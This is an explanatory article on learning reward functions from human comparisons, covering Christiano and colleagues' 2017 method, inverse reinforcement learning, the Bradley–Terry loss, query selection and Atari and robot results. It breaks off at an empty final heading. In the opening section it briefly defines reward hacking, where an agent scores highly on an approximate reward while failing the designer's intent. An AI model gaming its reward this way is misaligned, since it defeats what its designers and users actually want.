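# Learning reward functions from human comparisons, from scratch and from demonstrations

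## Why learn a reward from comparisons?

Learning a reward function from human comparisons is a way to train an agent when nobody has written down a formula for the behaviour they want. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function that fits those choices, and the agent practises until its behaviour scores well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the method work on video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Other researchers had already been trying the idea on much smaller problems for several years.

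In one of the 2017 experiments, researchers taught the Hopper, a single jointed leg in a physics simulator, to do backflips. This took them 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The trained robot could repeatedly flip backwards and land upright.

The Hopper is an agent, meaning something that receives observations and takes actions. At each time step it observes its own position and speed and applies a torque at each joint. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action from what it observes. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions. A clip is a short piece of a trajectory, one to two seconds long in these experiments.

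A reward function assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to maximise the total. The agent acts, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The total usually includes a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less, so a trajectory is worth $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. If the reward function leaves something out, training does not push the policy towards it.

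That makes the reward function hard to write. A reward for height would probably teach the Hopper to jump, and a reward for backward rotation might teach it to thrash about on the floor. A bonus for landing upright would have to be weighted against the other terms. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the blog post that accompanied the 2017 paper, the researchers describe spending two hours on a reward function for the backflip. It worked, but they found the result much less elegant than the flip they got from comparisons. The example shows that even a movement anyone can describe in a word takes experts some time to put into a formula. It shows little about quality, because it is a single trick judged by the people who invented the rival method.

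Their experience seems typical. According to the entry on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning, engineers often spend significant effort tweaking a reward function until the best policy under it is the one they had in mind. The difficulty is worse for household jobs. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which function. A designer can settle for a rough approximation, but then the agent may engage in reward hacking, which means finding behaviour that scores highly on the approximation but fails at what the designer intended.

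### What demonstrations can teach

If the goal is hard to write down, a person might demonstrate it instead. In imitation learning, the agent copies a demonstrator. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, records what the demonstrator observed and did at each step, then trains the policy like a classifier to predict the action from the observation, without a reward function. But somebody has to be able to perform the task, and Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that some tasks are too hard for people to do well and that good demonstrations are expensive to collect in quantity. The robot's body can also be an obstacle, since it may be unlike a human's, as the Hopper's is. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, mention robots with more moving parts than a simple set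 of controls can handle, and simulated helicopters that only an expert can fly.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead uses demonstrations to infer a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as finding the unknown reward function under which the given behaviour is optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train an agent on that reward. Because the reward captures the demonstrator's goal, the agent can pursue it in situations where copying the demonstrator's exact movements would be useless. Early methods kept the search manageable by restricting the form of the reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights had to be found. For a car, the features might be its average speed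 and how often it leaves the road.

Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't settle what their reward function is. Ng and Russell proved that a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ contains the same probabilities when the agent takes action $a$ everywhere. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the long-run discounted reward from each state. The condition is therefore that departing from the policy for a single step never increases this reward. Many different $R$ satisfy this condition.

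Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why observed behaviour doesn't identify a single reward. First, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, doesn't change which policy is best, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states create the same incentives. The third reason is the troublesome one. Two rewards with different incentives can both fit the behaviour that the observer saw. Suppose someone managed to steer the Hopper through a backflip. A reward for turning backwards and a reward for getting the foot above the body might both make that flip the best behaviour on an empty floor, but next to a wall, the second might favour a handstand.

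If the aim is only a good policy in the same environment, any reward with the same optimal policies will do, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. But such a reward may lead to the wrong behaviour when the agent moves to a new environment. More varied evidence helps. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove the third kind of ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) add an entropy term, which favours policies that keep some randomness, and prove that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also starts from the fact that one task cannot identify a reward.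 All of these methods still need someone who can do the task well.

### Judging instead of showing or scoring

Most people can judge a backflip, even though very few can do one. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) ranks training methods by how much expertise they require from the person. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires the most, since someone must assign a reward to every state. IRL requires a demonstration of the solution, which takes less expertise. Correcting and improving the agent's own attempt is easier, and ranking two attempts is easier still. Comparisons also provide information that is missing from demonstrations, which show only good behaviour. A rater can say which of two failed attempts came closer to success, which is useful early in training, when every attempt fails. The agent is also physically capable of whichever behaviour the rater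 prefers, because it produced both attempts itself.

Comparing clips doesn't require a rater to keep to a fixed scale, as giving each clip a mark out of ten would. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same mark comes to mean something different. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks.

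They also tested whether comparisons make better training data when human inconsistency plays no part. A program that knew the true reward supplied either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than whether they were positive or negative, neither kind of data was consistently better.

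Deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch and reward directly. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's judgements from a small sample and can then score all of the experience. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

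### Preference learning before 2017

Earlier methods kept human effort low in another way, by assuming a good deal about what the person's standard looked like.

Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learned from direct ratings. A trainer watched the agent and pressed one key to approve or another to disapprove. The program fitted a model that predicted the rating of each action in each state, and the agent took the action with the highest predicted rating. It did not add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer would weigh an action's later effects before pressing the key. In effect, the trainer had to do the long-term planning, which is a heavy demand. The framework allows any model that can learn step by step, including a neural network, but the tests used a weighted sum of features.

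TAMER's trainers were real people, at least a quarter of whom could not program. Nine of them trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods had learned nothing by then, but went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Agents trained on human ratings therefore learned faster at first but ended up playing far worse. The trainers' own skill probably wasn't what limited them, since Zhang and colleagues recount that Deep TAMER, a 2018 successor with a deep network, produced an agent that outperformed the people who had trained it.

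In swarm robotics, a designer knows what the swarm should do but can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate how it should behave. This problem led Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag to use comparisons. In their 2011 paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, the robot performed a whole trajectory and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. The program grouped similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each trajectory by a list $u$ of the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. A trajectory's score was $\langle w, u\rangle$, the sum of each cluster's weight times the fraction of time spent there. The program chose the smallest weights that put each preferred trajectory ahead by a fixed margin, with a penalty for every ranking the weights violated.

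A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, kept this scoring rule and added a way of choosing which trajectory to show next, so as to learn more from each ranking. They tested the method on driving an underpowered car up a hill and on choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. On both tasks, it needed about 15 rankings to match an IRL method that had started with an expert's demonstration. A program, rather than a person, did the ranking. In the cancer task, it favoured the treatment that left the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months.

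Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, which they describe as assuming a reward linear in hand-coded features. The reward is linear in both papers, but the 2012 paper's features came out of the clustering without any knowledge of the task, so they were not hand-coded. "Hand-coded" does fit part of the 2014 paper, in which the program balanced a pole on a cart using nine bell-shaped features spread over the pole's angle and angular velocity.

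The clusters' main weakness was that their number grows exponentially with the dimension of the sensor data, and what the program learns about one cluster does not carry over to its neighbours. In the 2014 experiments, the program needed two rankings on average to balance the pole using the nine features. It needed 30 on a grid of only 25 squares, where it recorded just the time spent on each square. Akrour and colleagues attributed the higher number to a representation that ignored which squares were neighbours. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but the explanation is plausible.

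In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also from 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed the rater pairs of short clips that began from the same state, instead of whole trajectories. They assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind and preferred the clip closer to what this policy would have done, measured by the distance between states and between actions at each step. The learner inferred the policy itself, rather than a reward in the usual sense. The policy had between 12 and 100 parameters acting on features that the researchers had chosen. This is a narrow idea of preference, because a Hopper that flipped well but in a different style from the target would lose to a clumsier imitation. Here too a program gave the answers, and it compared clips by the same rule that the learner assumed, so the good results on four small control problems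 are little evidence of how people would have answered.

Christiano and colleagues dropped most of these restrictions. They fed observations (for Atari, the last four screens) directly into a deep network, so they needed neither a list of features nor a clustering step. They did not assume that the rater's choices were based on a target policy, and the two clips in a pair could start from different states. They still assumed that a person's preference depends on a sum of rewards, one for each step of the clip. Learning a reward without a fixed set of features took roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's methods used, but the human time grew less than tenfold because each comparison involved only a second or two of behaviour.

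## How does an agent learn a reward when it starts from nothing?

At the start of the backflip experiment, the Hopper moved at random, and the reward model had no information about backflips. At first, it could learn only from the rater's choices between pairs of clumsy movements. By the end, the policy had about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI.

The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues maintains two neural networks. One is the policy $\pi$. The other is the reward model $\hat r$, which takes an observation and an action and returns a number. Three processes update them:

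1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips out of the resulting trajectories and sends them to a rater.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

All three processes run at the same time. The first sends trajectories to the second, the second sends comparisons to the third, and the third sends new reward-model parameters back to the first.

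*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes rebuilding the system as a side project. In Rahtz's code, the process that trains the policy never waits for the rater. If earlier clips are still in the queue, it discards the new ones, since clips take almost no effort to make. The program never discards a comparison, because each one takes a person's time.

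If the policy began learning from an untrained reward model, it might settle into bad behaviour before the rater's answers had any effect. Christiano and colleagues therefore started by collecting comparisons of clips from the untrained policy. They collected a quarter of all comparisons this way on the robot tasks, and 500 on each Atari game. On Atari, they also trained the reward model for 200 passes through this first batch before the policy started to learn. Rahtz did the same when training an agent to keep level with the other cars in the racing game Enduro. Rahtz spent about an hour giving the 500 comparisons, half an hour fitting the reward model, and another hour training the policy while giving more comparisons.

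### What the rater sees and does

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the rater's screen, with two clips side by side above four buttons: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, and can't tell. In most of the experiments on standard tasks, the raters were contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. They compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task and took three to five seconds over each.

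Contractors were asked to select the clip in which better things happened and to judge only events they could see in the clips. A short guide explained what "better" meant for each task. When the Hopper's task was to move forward, for example, its body's movement to the right mattered most, and height broke ties. In Space Invaders, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before rating it, because short clips often make little sense to someone who has never played.

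The guide also told the people comparing clips to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so a later level or more spare lives didn't make a clip better. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they could treat its play as average, but if it died during the clip, they were to judge the clip bad. These rules suit the reward model because it predicts each choice only from the rewards within the clips.

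One instruction affects the shape of the reward. In Reacher, a robot arm has to hold its tip close to a target. Contractors were told that staying at an intermediate distance throughout a clip was better than being near for part of it and far away for the rest. A sum of rewards can capture this preference if the penalty grows faster than the distance. If the penalty is the squared distance, for example, one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 give a total penalty of 4, while two steps at distance 1 give a total of 2.

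The researchers had already stated the goal, so the contractors did not have to decide what good behaviour was. The experiments on standard tasks therefore test whether raters can pass a stated goal on to an agent. They provide less evidence about whether the method can discover what raters themselves want.

### From answers to a reward function

The reward model scores single steps, but the rater judges whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the probability of preferring a clip grows exponentially with its total reward. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips, and $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ for the event that the rater prefers the first. The predicted probability is

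$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to score items from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same idea, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving an estimate of the probability that one beats the other. Here, the difference between two clips' scores gives an estimate of the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

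Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first exponential gives a simpler form. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted totals of the two clips,

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

The probability that the rater picks one clip over the other depends only on the difference between their totals. If the reward model predicts a total of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the probability that the rater picks the first is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. The sum has no discount factor, so a reward counts equally wherever it falls in the clip.

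The program records each answer as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, in which $\mu$ divides a weight of 1 between the two clips. A clear preference puts all the weight on the chosen clip, and "equal" puts half on each. If the rater cannot compare the clips, the program leaves the pair out of the database. Training then adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the answer the rater gave:

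$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \big( -\mu_1 \log p - \mu_2 \log (1 - p) \big).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the weights that $\mu$ gives to the two clips.

For the clips with predicted totals of 2 and 1, the four possible answers have these effects:

| Rater's answer | Recorded $\mu$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
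| Clip 1 is better | (1, 0) | $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ |
| Clip 2 is better | (0, 1) | $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$ |
| Equal | (½, ½) | about 0.81 |
| Cannot compare | nothing | none |

The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two predicted totals are equal, so training on a tie in this example would pull the totals together.

The derivative of the loss shows how a rater's answer about whole clips changes the predicted reward at each step. For every step of the first clip, the derivative with respect to the predicted reward is $p - \mu_1$. If the rater agrees with the prediction, this is $0.73 - 1 = -0.27$, and training slightly raises the predicted rewards in the first clip and lowers those in the second. If the rater disagrees, the derivative is 0.73, so training moves the rewards in the opposite direction, with a gradient nearly three times as large.

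Each comparison pushes the predicted reward for every step in a clip up or down equally, because a single answer doesn't show which moment decided it. The network can learn which moments matter only from many comparisons. If clips in which the Hopper lands on its side usually lose, whatever else happens in them, the predicted reward for landing that way will fall.

The same loss can be used to fit models that don't assume people judge clips by their summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute that assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, but they fit their alternative by minimising this loss.

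### Allowing for random answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips widens. Real raters don't behave like that, since someone can press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Half of all random answers favour each clip, so the probability used in the loss becomes

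$$\hat P' = 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9\,\hat P = 0.05 + 0.9\,\hat P.$$

In the worked example, this adjustment lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71. The change is much larger for confident predictions. If the predicted totals are 10 and 0 and the rater picks the second clip, the plain formula gives a loss of 10. The adjusted formula never gives an answer a probability below 0.05, so the loss stays at about 3, which limits the influence of a single mistaken answer.

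The 2017 paper describes this adjustment only in words. The formula appears in *preference comparisons*, a module that implements the method in the open-source library imitation, but the module sets the chance of a random answer to zero by default. Knox and colleagues give an equivalent formula and point out that the 2017 paper never explains where the 10% came from. They estimated the figure from their data, which seems better because the error rate presumably depends on the task and the rater.

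### The reward networks and the risk of memorising

For the robot tasks, the reward model was a small network with two layers of 64 units. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot.

The Atari reward model took as input a stack of four successive screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, since a single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The stack passed through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns. Each layer had 16 filters, 7 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second and 3 in the last two. A further layer of 64 units led to a single number, the predicted reward. The clips were 25 time steps long, or about 1.7 seconds.

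Networks like these can memorise a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons without learning anything that carries over to new clips. One safeguard was to train an ensemble of three reward models and average their predictions. Each model trained on its own random sample of the database, drawn with replacement, so that mistakes caused by the quirks of one sample would partly cancel out. The models could settle on different scales, so the researchers normalised their outputs before averaging to keep the model with the largest numbers from dominating.

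*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still treats averaging over an ensemble of reward models as best practice. Its four ensemble members are overlapping parts of one network, which takes less computation than training four separate networks.

A second safeguard was $\ell_2$ regularisation, a penalty on large network weights that favours simpler functions. The right strength for the penalty is hard to know in advance, particularly when the data keep growing, so the researchers adjusted it during training. For each model, they held out a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the comparisons as a validation set and tuned the penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests that the model is memorising the training comparisons, while a lower ratio suggests that the penalty could be weaker. The Atari networks also used dropout,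 which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

### Which clips to show

The rater's time is scarce, so it makes sense to ask about pairs of clips whose answers will improve the reward model. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed from the agent's latest interactions with the environment. Each of the three reward models predicted the probability that the rater would prefer the first clip. The rater then saw the pairs for which these predictions had the highest variance.

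Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but only the first pair would go to the rater. The models disagree about that pair, so at least two of their predictions must be wrong, and the rater's answer could help correct them. The models agree that the clips in the second pair are about equally good, and the rater's answer may be close to random.

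The researchers called this a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that it was no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped it. Rahtz also chose clips at random, after early experiments suggested that training was more likely to succeed that way. One explanation Rahtz offers is that the models disagree most about strange clips, so the rater spends too little time on ordinary ones. These sources don't report any test of that explanation.

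Ideally, the program would ask the question whose answer is most useful, but Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, note that finding the best questions is computationally intractable. More recent work seeks better approximations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot picks the query whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the weights of its reward function. That function scores a set of features, which restores some of the structure that the 2017 method did without. *UBP2* (2026) criticises the usual strategies for ignoring how good the behaviour in a clip is. Its own rule searches all of the agent's stored experience and favours pairs of clips with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty.

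Choosing pairs carefully may bring only a small gain. An experiment in *LEMUR* (2026) compared choosing pairs at random with choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger. Choosing uncertain pairs helped only modestly, and the amount of behaviour that each query covered mattered much more. This is a single experiment, but it agrees with the mixed results from 2017 and 2018.

### When to ask, and which answers to keep

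Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons less and less often as training went on. On the robot tasks, the rate after $T$ frames was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000},$$

so it had halved after 2 million frames and fallen to a quarter after 6 million. On Atari, the constant was 5 million. The schedule is a compromise. The policy needs a good reward model from the beginning, which favours asking early. But a better policy reaches situations that never appeared in the early clips, so some questions have to wait. With human raters the schedule was only approximate, because contractors worked at uneven speeds.

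Old answers can also outweigh new ones. By the end of an Atari run with 5,500 comparisons, many would show ways of playing that the agent had long since stopped using. The researchers therefore had the third process train the reward model in a continuous loop on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave recent answers more weight. They dropped the 500 comparisons of random play first.

### Training the policy on a reward that keeps changing

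The agent learns from the reward model's score for each step by ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the scores change as new comparisons arrive, so behaviour that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because researchers had already used them successfully with changing rewards. These methods use the agent's experience to estimate which changes to the policy's parameters would raise the total reward. The Atari agents used advantage actor-critic (A2C), and the robots used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy.

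The researchers kept settings that had worked on ordinary tasks, except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for acting unpredictably. They adjusted it because a policy that has stopped exploring may not adapt when the reward changes.

Both algorithms are on-policy, meaning that they learn from fresh experience and then discard it. This avoids outdated rewards but uses a great deal of experience. PEBBLE, a later method described by Lee and colleagues, stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, recalculating all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. Because a random policy produces clips that are too alike for a rater to say much about them, PEBBLE first trains the agent, without human feedback, to visit as wide a variety of states as it can. Raters start comparing clips only after this stage.

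The predicted rewards also need a sensible average and scale. Adding 5 to the reward of every step leaves every comparison unchanged, because both clips have the same number of steps and the extra amounts cancel. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the predictions to an average of zero. They also rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Rescaling doesn't change the best policy, but it changes the size of the learning algorithm's updates. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, after finding in experiments that the value mattered for stable training.

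Rahtz's training runs failed for a couple of months because of mistakes in normalising the rewards and the pixel data. The reward model predicted comparisons accurately throughout, so the usual check did not reveal the problem. A reward model can rank clips well and still be useless for training if the policy receives its rewards on the wrong scale.

### Removing hints about the goal

In many standard tasks, an episode ends when the agent fails, such as when a robot falls over. This reveals part of the goal. If every step has a positive reward, the agent can collect more by staying upright for longer, whatever else the reward model has learned. The agent does best to fall over at once if every step has a negative reward. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether the rewards should be positive or negative, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes both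 clips' totals by the same amount.

The documentation of the imitation library explains that episodes of varying length can make results misleading. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and the episode ends when the pole falls, a reward learner can solve the task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. The documentation also mentions that GAIL, a method that learns from demonstrations, reached a third of expert performance without seeing any. By default, the library now blocks training this kind of algorithm on tasks with episodes of varying length.

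Christiano and colleagues had already removed such endings from their experiments. In the robot tasks, they replaced them with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons. In Atari, the game still restarted after ending, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over.

The researchers also covered the score on Atari screens with a black rectangle, because the reward model could otherwise learn to predict reward from the score instead of learning what good play looks like. They covered the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider too. On the robot tasks, they removed the usual penalty for large torques from the true reward, since a person watching a clip cannot see torques and so could not have taught the agent to avoid them.

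### Which parts can be left out

Rahtz left out several of these refinements. The rebuilt system had a single reward model, random choice of clips, a constant rate of questions, dropout as the only regularisation, and no allowance for random answers. It still learned to play Pong from synthetic comparisons and to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human ones. This suggests that the basic loop accounts for most of the performance, at least on simple games. Rahtz did not run a full version for comparison, so the refinements may still help, and harder tasks may need them.

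Even the simplified system was fragile. Rahtz had expected the project to take three months, but it took eight. Rahtz once corrected a mistake in the dropout code, which had been switching off different units for the two clips in a pair. The reward model's accuracy stayed the same, but the policy stopped learning. Near the end, Rahtz reran the easiest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, three times with settings that had worked before. Only one run succeeded.

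## How well does the from-scratch start work?

Christiano and colleagues tested mostly on tasks that already had a programmed reward. The agents learning from comparisons never saw this reward, but the researchers could use it to measure how well they had learned. Some agents learned from human comparisons, and others from a synthetic rater, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers also trained agents on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. They expected the agents learning from comparisons to come close to these agents, but not beat them, with far less information about the goal.

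### Eight robot tasks

The robot tasks came from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Five robots (the Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant) had to move to the right, and the Reacher had to hold its arm near a target. The other two tasks were to balance a single pendulum and to balance a jointed pair. Human raters gave 700 comparisons per task, and the synthetic rater gave 350, 700 or 1,400.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it did slightly better than agents that received the true reward. This is odd, because the synthetic comparisons were based only on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier. In the conference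 version of the paper, they add that the gain may instead come from small differences in the scale of the rewards or in the entropy bonus. If so, it isn't evidence that learned rewards are better than programmed ones.

Human comparisons were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was the Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned much better from human comparisons. The researchers had told the contractors to judge first by whether the robot was standing upright, and to use speed only to break ties. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. The advantage therefore seems to have come from the researchers' instructions rather than from anything the contractors noticed themselves.

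The human results rest on less evidence than the synthetic ones, because each comes from a single run, while each synthetic result is an average of five. One of the researchers gave the comparisons for the Reacher and the Cheetah because time was short, and the Hopper progressed irregularly because a contractor departed from the usual schedule. A gap between human and synthetic feedback on one task could easily be due to chance, but the broad agreement across eight tasks is more convincing.

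### Seven Atari games

The Atari agents trained for 50 million time steps on images of the screen. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game, again in a single run. The researchers averaged the results for the synthetic rater over three runs.

The method had more trouble with Atari games. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic comparisons eventually came close too, but took longer. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, though they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons.

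On most games, human comparisons worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic ones. Often 5,500 human comparisons performed about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap. Contractors made mistakes, and different contractors working on the same run may have applied different standards. Because they also worked at uneven speeds, many of their comparisons could come from a short stretch of training and cover a narrow range of situations. The experiments don't show how much each of these mattered.

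Qbert was the clearest failure. The player has to change the colour of blocks without jumping off the side or running into enemies, and the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Since synthetic comparisons worked on this game, the problem was probably the human feedback rather than the learning algorithm. The researchers suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge.

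In Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the synthetic rater's. The aim is to overtake other cars, which an agent steering at random hardly ever manages. The synthetic rater therefore had little basis for preferring one early clip over another, and ordinary reinforcement learning had little reward to learn from. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn from their choices before it had passed many cars. It ended up better than an agent trained on the true reward with A3C, the algorithm family that the researchers used for Atari, but only comparable to DQN, an older algorithm that also learns from the game's reward. Human feedback made up for A3C's weak exploration in this game, but the result doesn't show that it is generally better than learning from the score.

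Leike and colleagues call the Enduro result superhuman, but they describe the failures more harshly than the paper does, writing that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout. The Breakout scores of 20 and 50 came from synthetic comparisons, so both accounts can be right if their blog post refers to the agent trained on human comparisons.

### Human time and money

The experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about \$36, for five hours at the US minimum wage. The day of computing for an Atari run cost about \$25. They concluded that using fewer comparisons would soon stop saving much money, because computing already cost almost as much. That conclusion depends on cheap raters, so it would not hold for a task that only a doctor or an engineer could judge.

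Published figures for the share of behaviour that people reviewed differ. The preprint and the printed conference paper both give less than 1%, the figure used here. Christiano and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives about 0.1%, as do Leike and colleagues. The higher figure fits the experiments better. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips total 45 minutes, or about 1% of the 70 hours of experience.

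### Behaviour without a programmed reward

The backflip was one of three behaviors the researchers taught without a programmed reward. They also taught the Half-Cheetah, a running robot, to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play to teach an agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The agent stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

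The evidence for these behaviours is weaker because there was no true reward to measure them against. The researchers gave the comparisons themselves and judged success by watching the agents. Rahtz independently got the same Enduro behaviour from human comparisons, which supports the Enduro result.

### Which design choices helped?

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see whether it matters. They used 700 synthetic comparisons on each robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game.

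| Published design | Alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of 1–2 seconds | Single frames (robot tasks only) | Clips did much better |
| Comparisons | Exact total reward of each clip | Comparisons did much better on robot tasks; neither was consistently better on Atari |
| Pairs on which the reward models disagree | Random pairs | Choosing by disagreement did worse on some tasks |
| Questions throughout training | Questions only at the start | Asking throughout did better |

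The researchers would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames as from clips. Longer clips made each comparison more informative but yielded less information per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, while with longer ones, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest clips for which rating time had begun to grow in this way.

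The ablations did not support choosing pairs by disagreement. In *PB2*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) point out that QPA, a 2024 method they regard as the state of the art, still picks pairs at random. It draws them from the current policy's behaviour, so the rater at least judges things the agent now does.

Driss and colleagues also suggest that disagreement is a poor guide to where the rater's help is needed because the reward models agree too readily. They trained several agents, each on its own reward model from an ensemble. If the models had captured the real uncertainty about what the rater wanted, the agents should have behaved differently. Instead, the models soon became very similar, and this set-up performed about as well as QPA, which uses a single reward model.

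### Why random behaviour is a poor place to start

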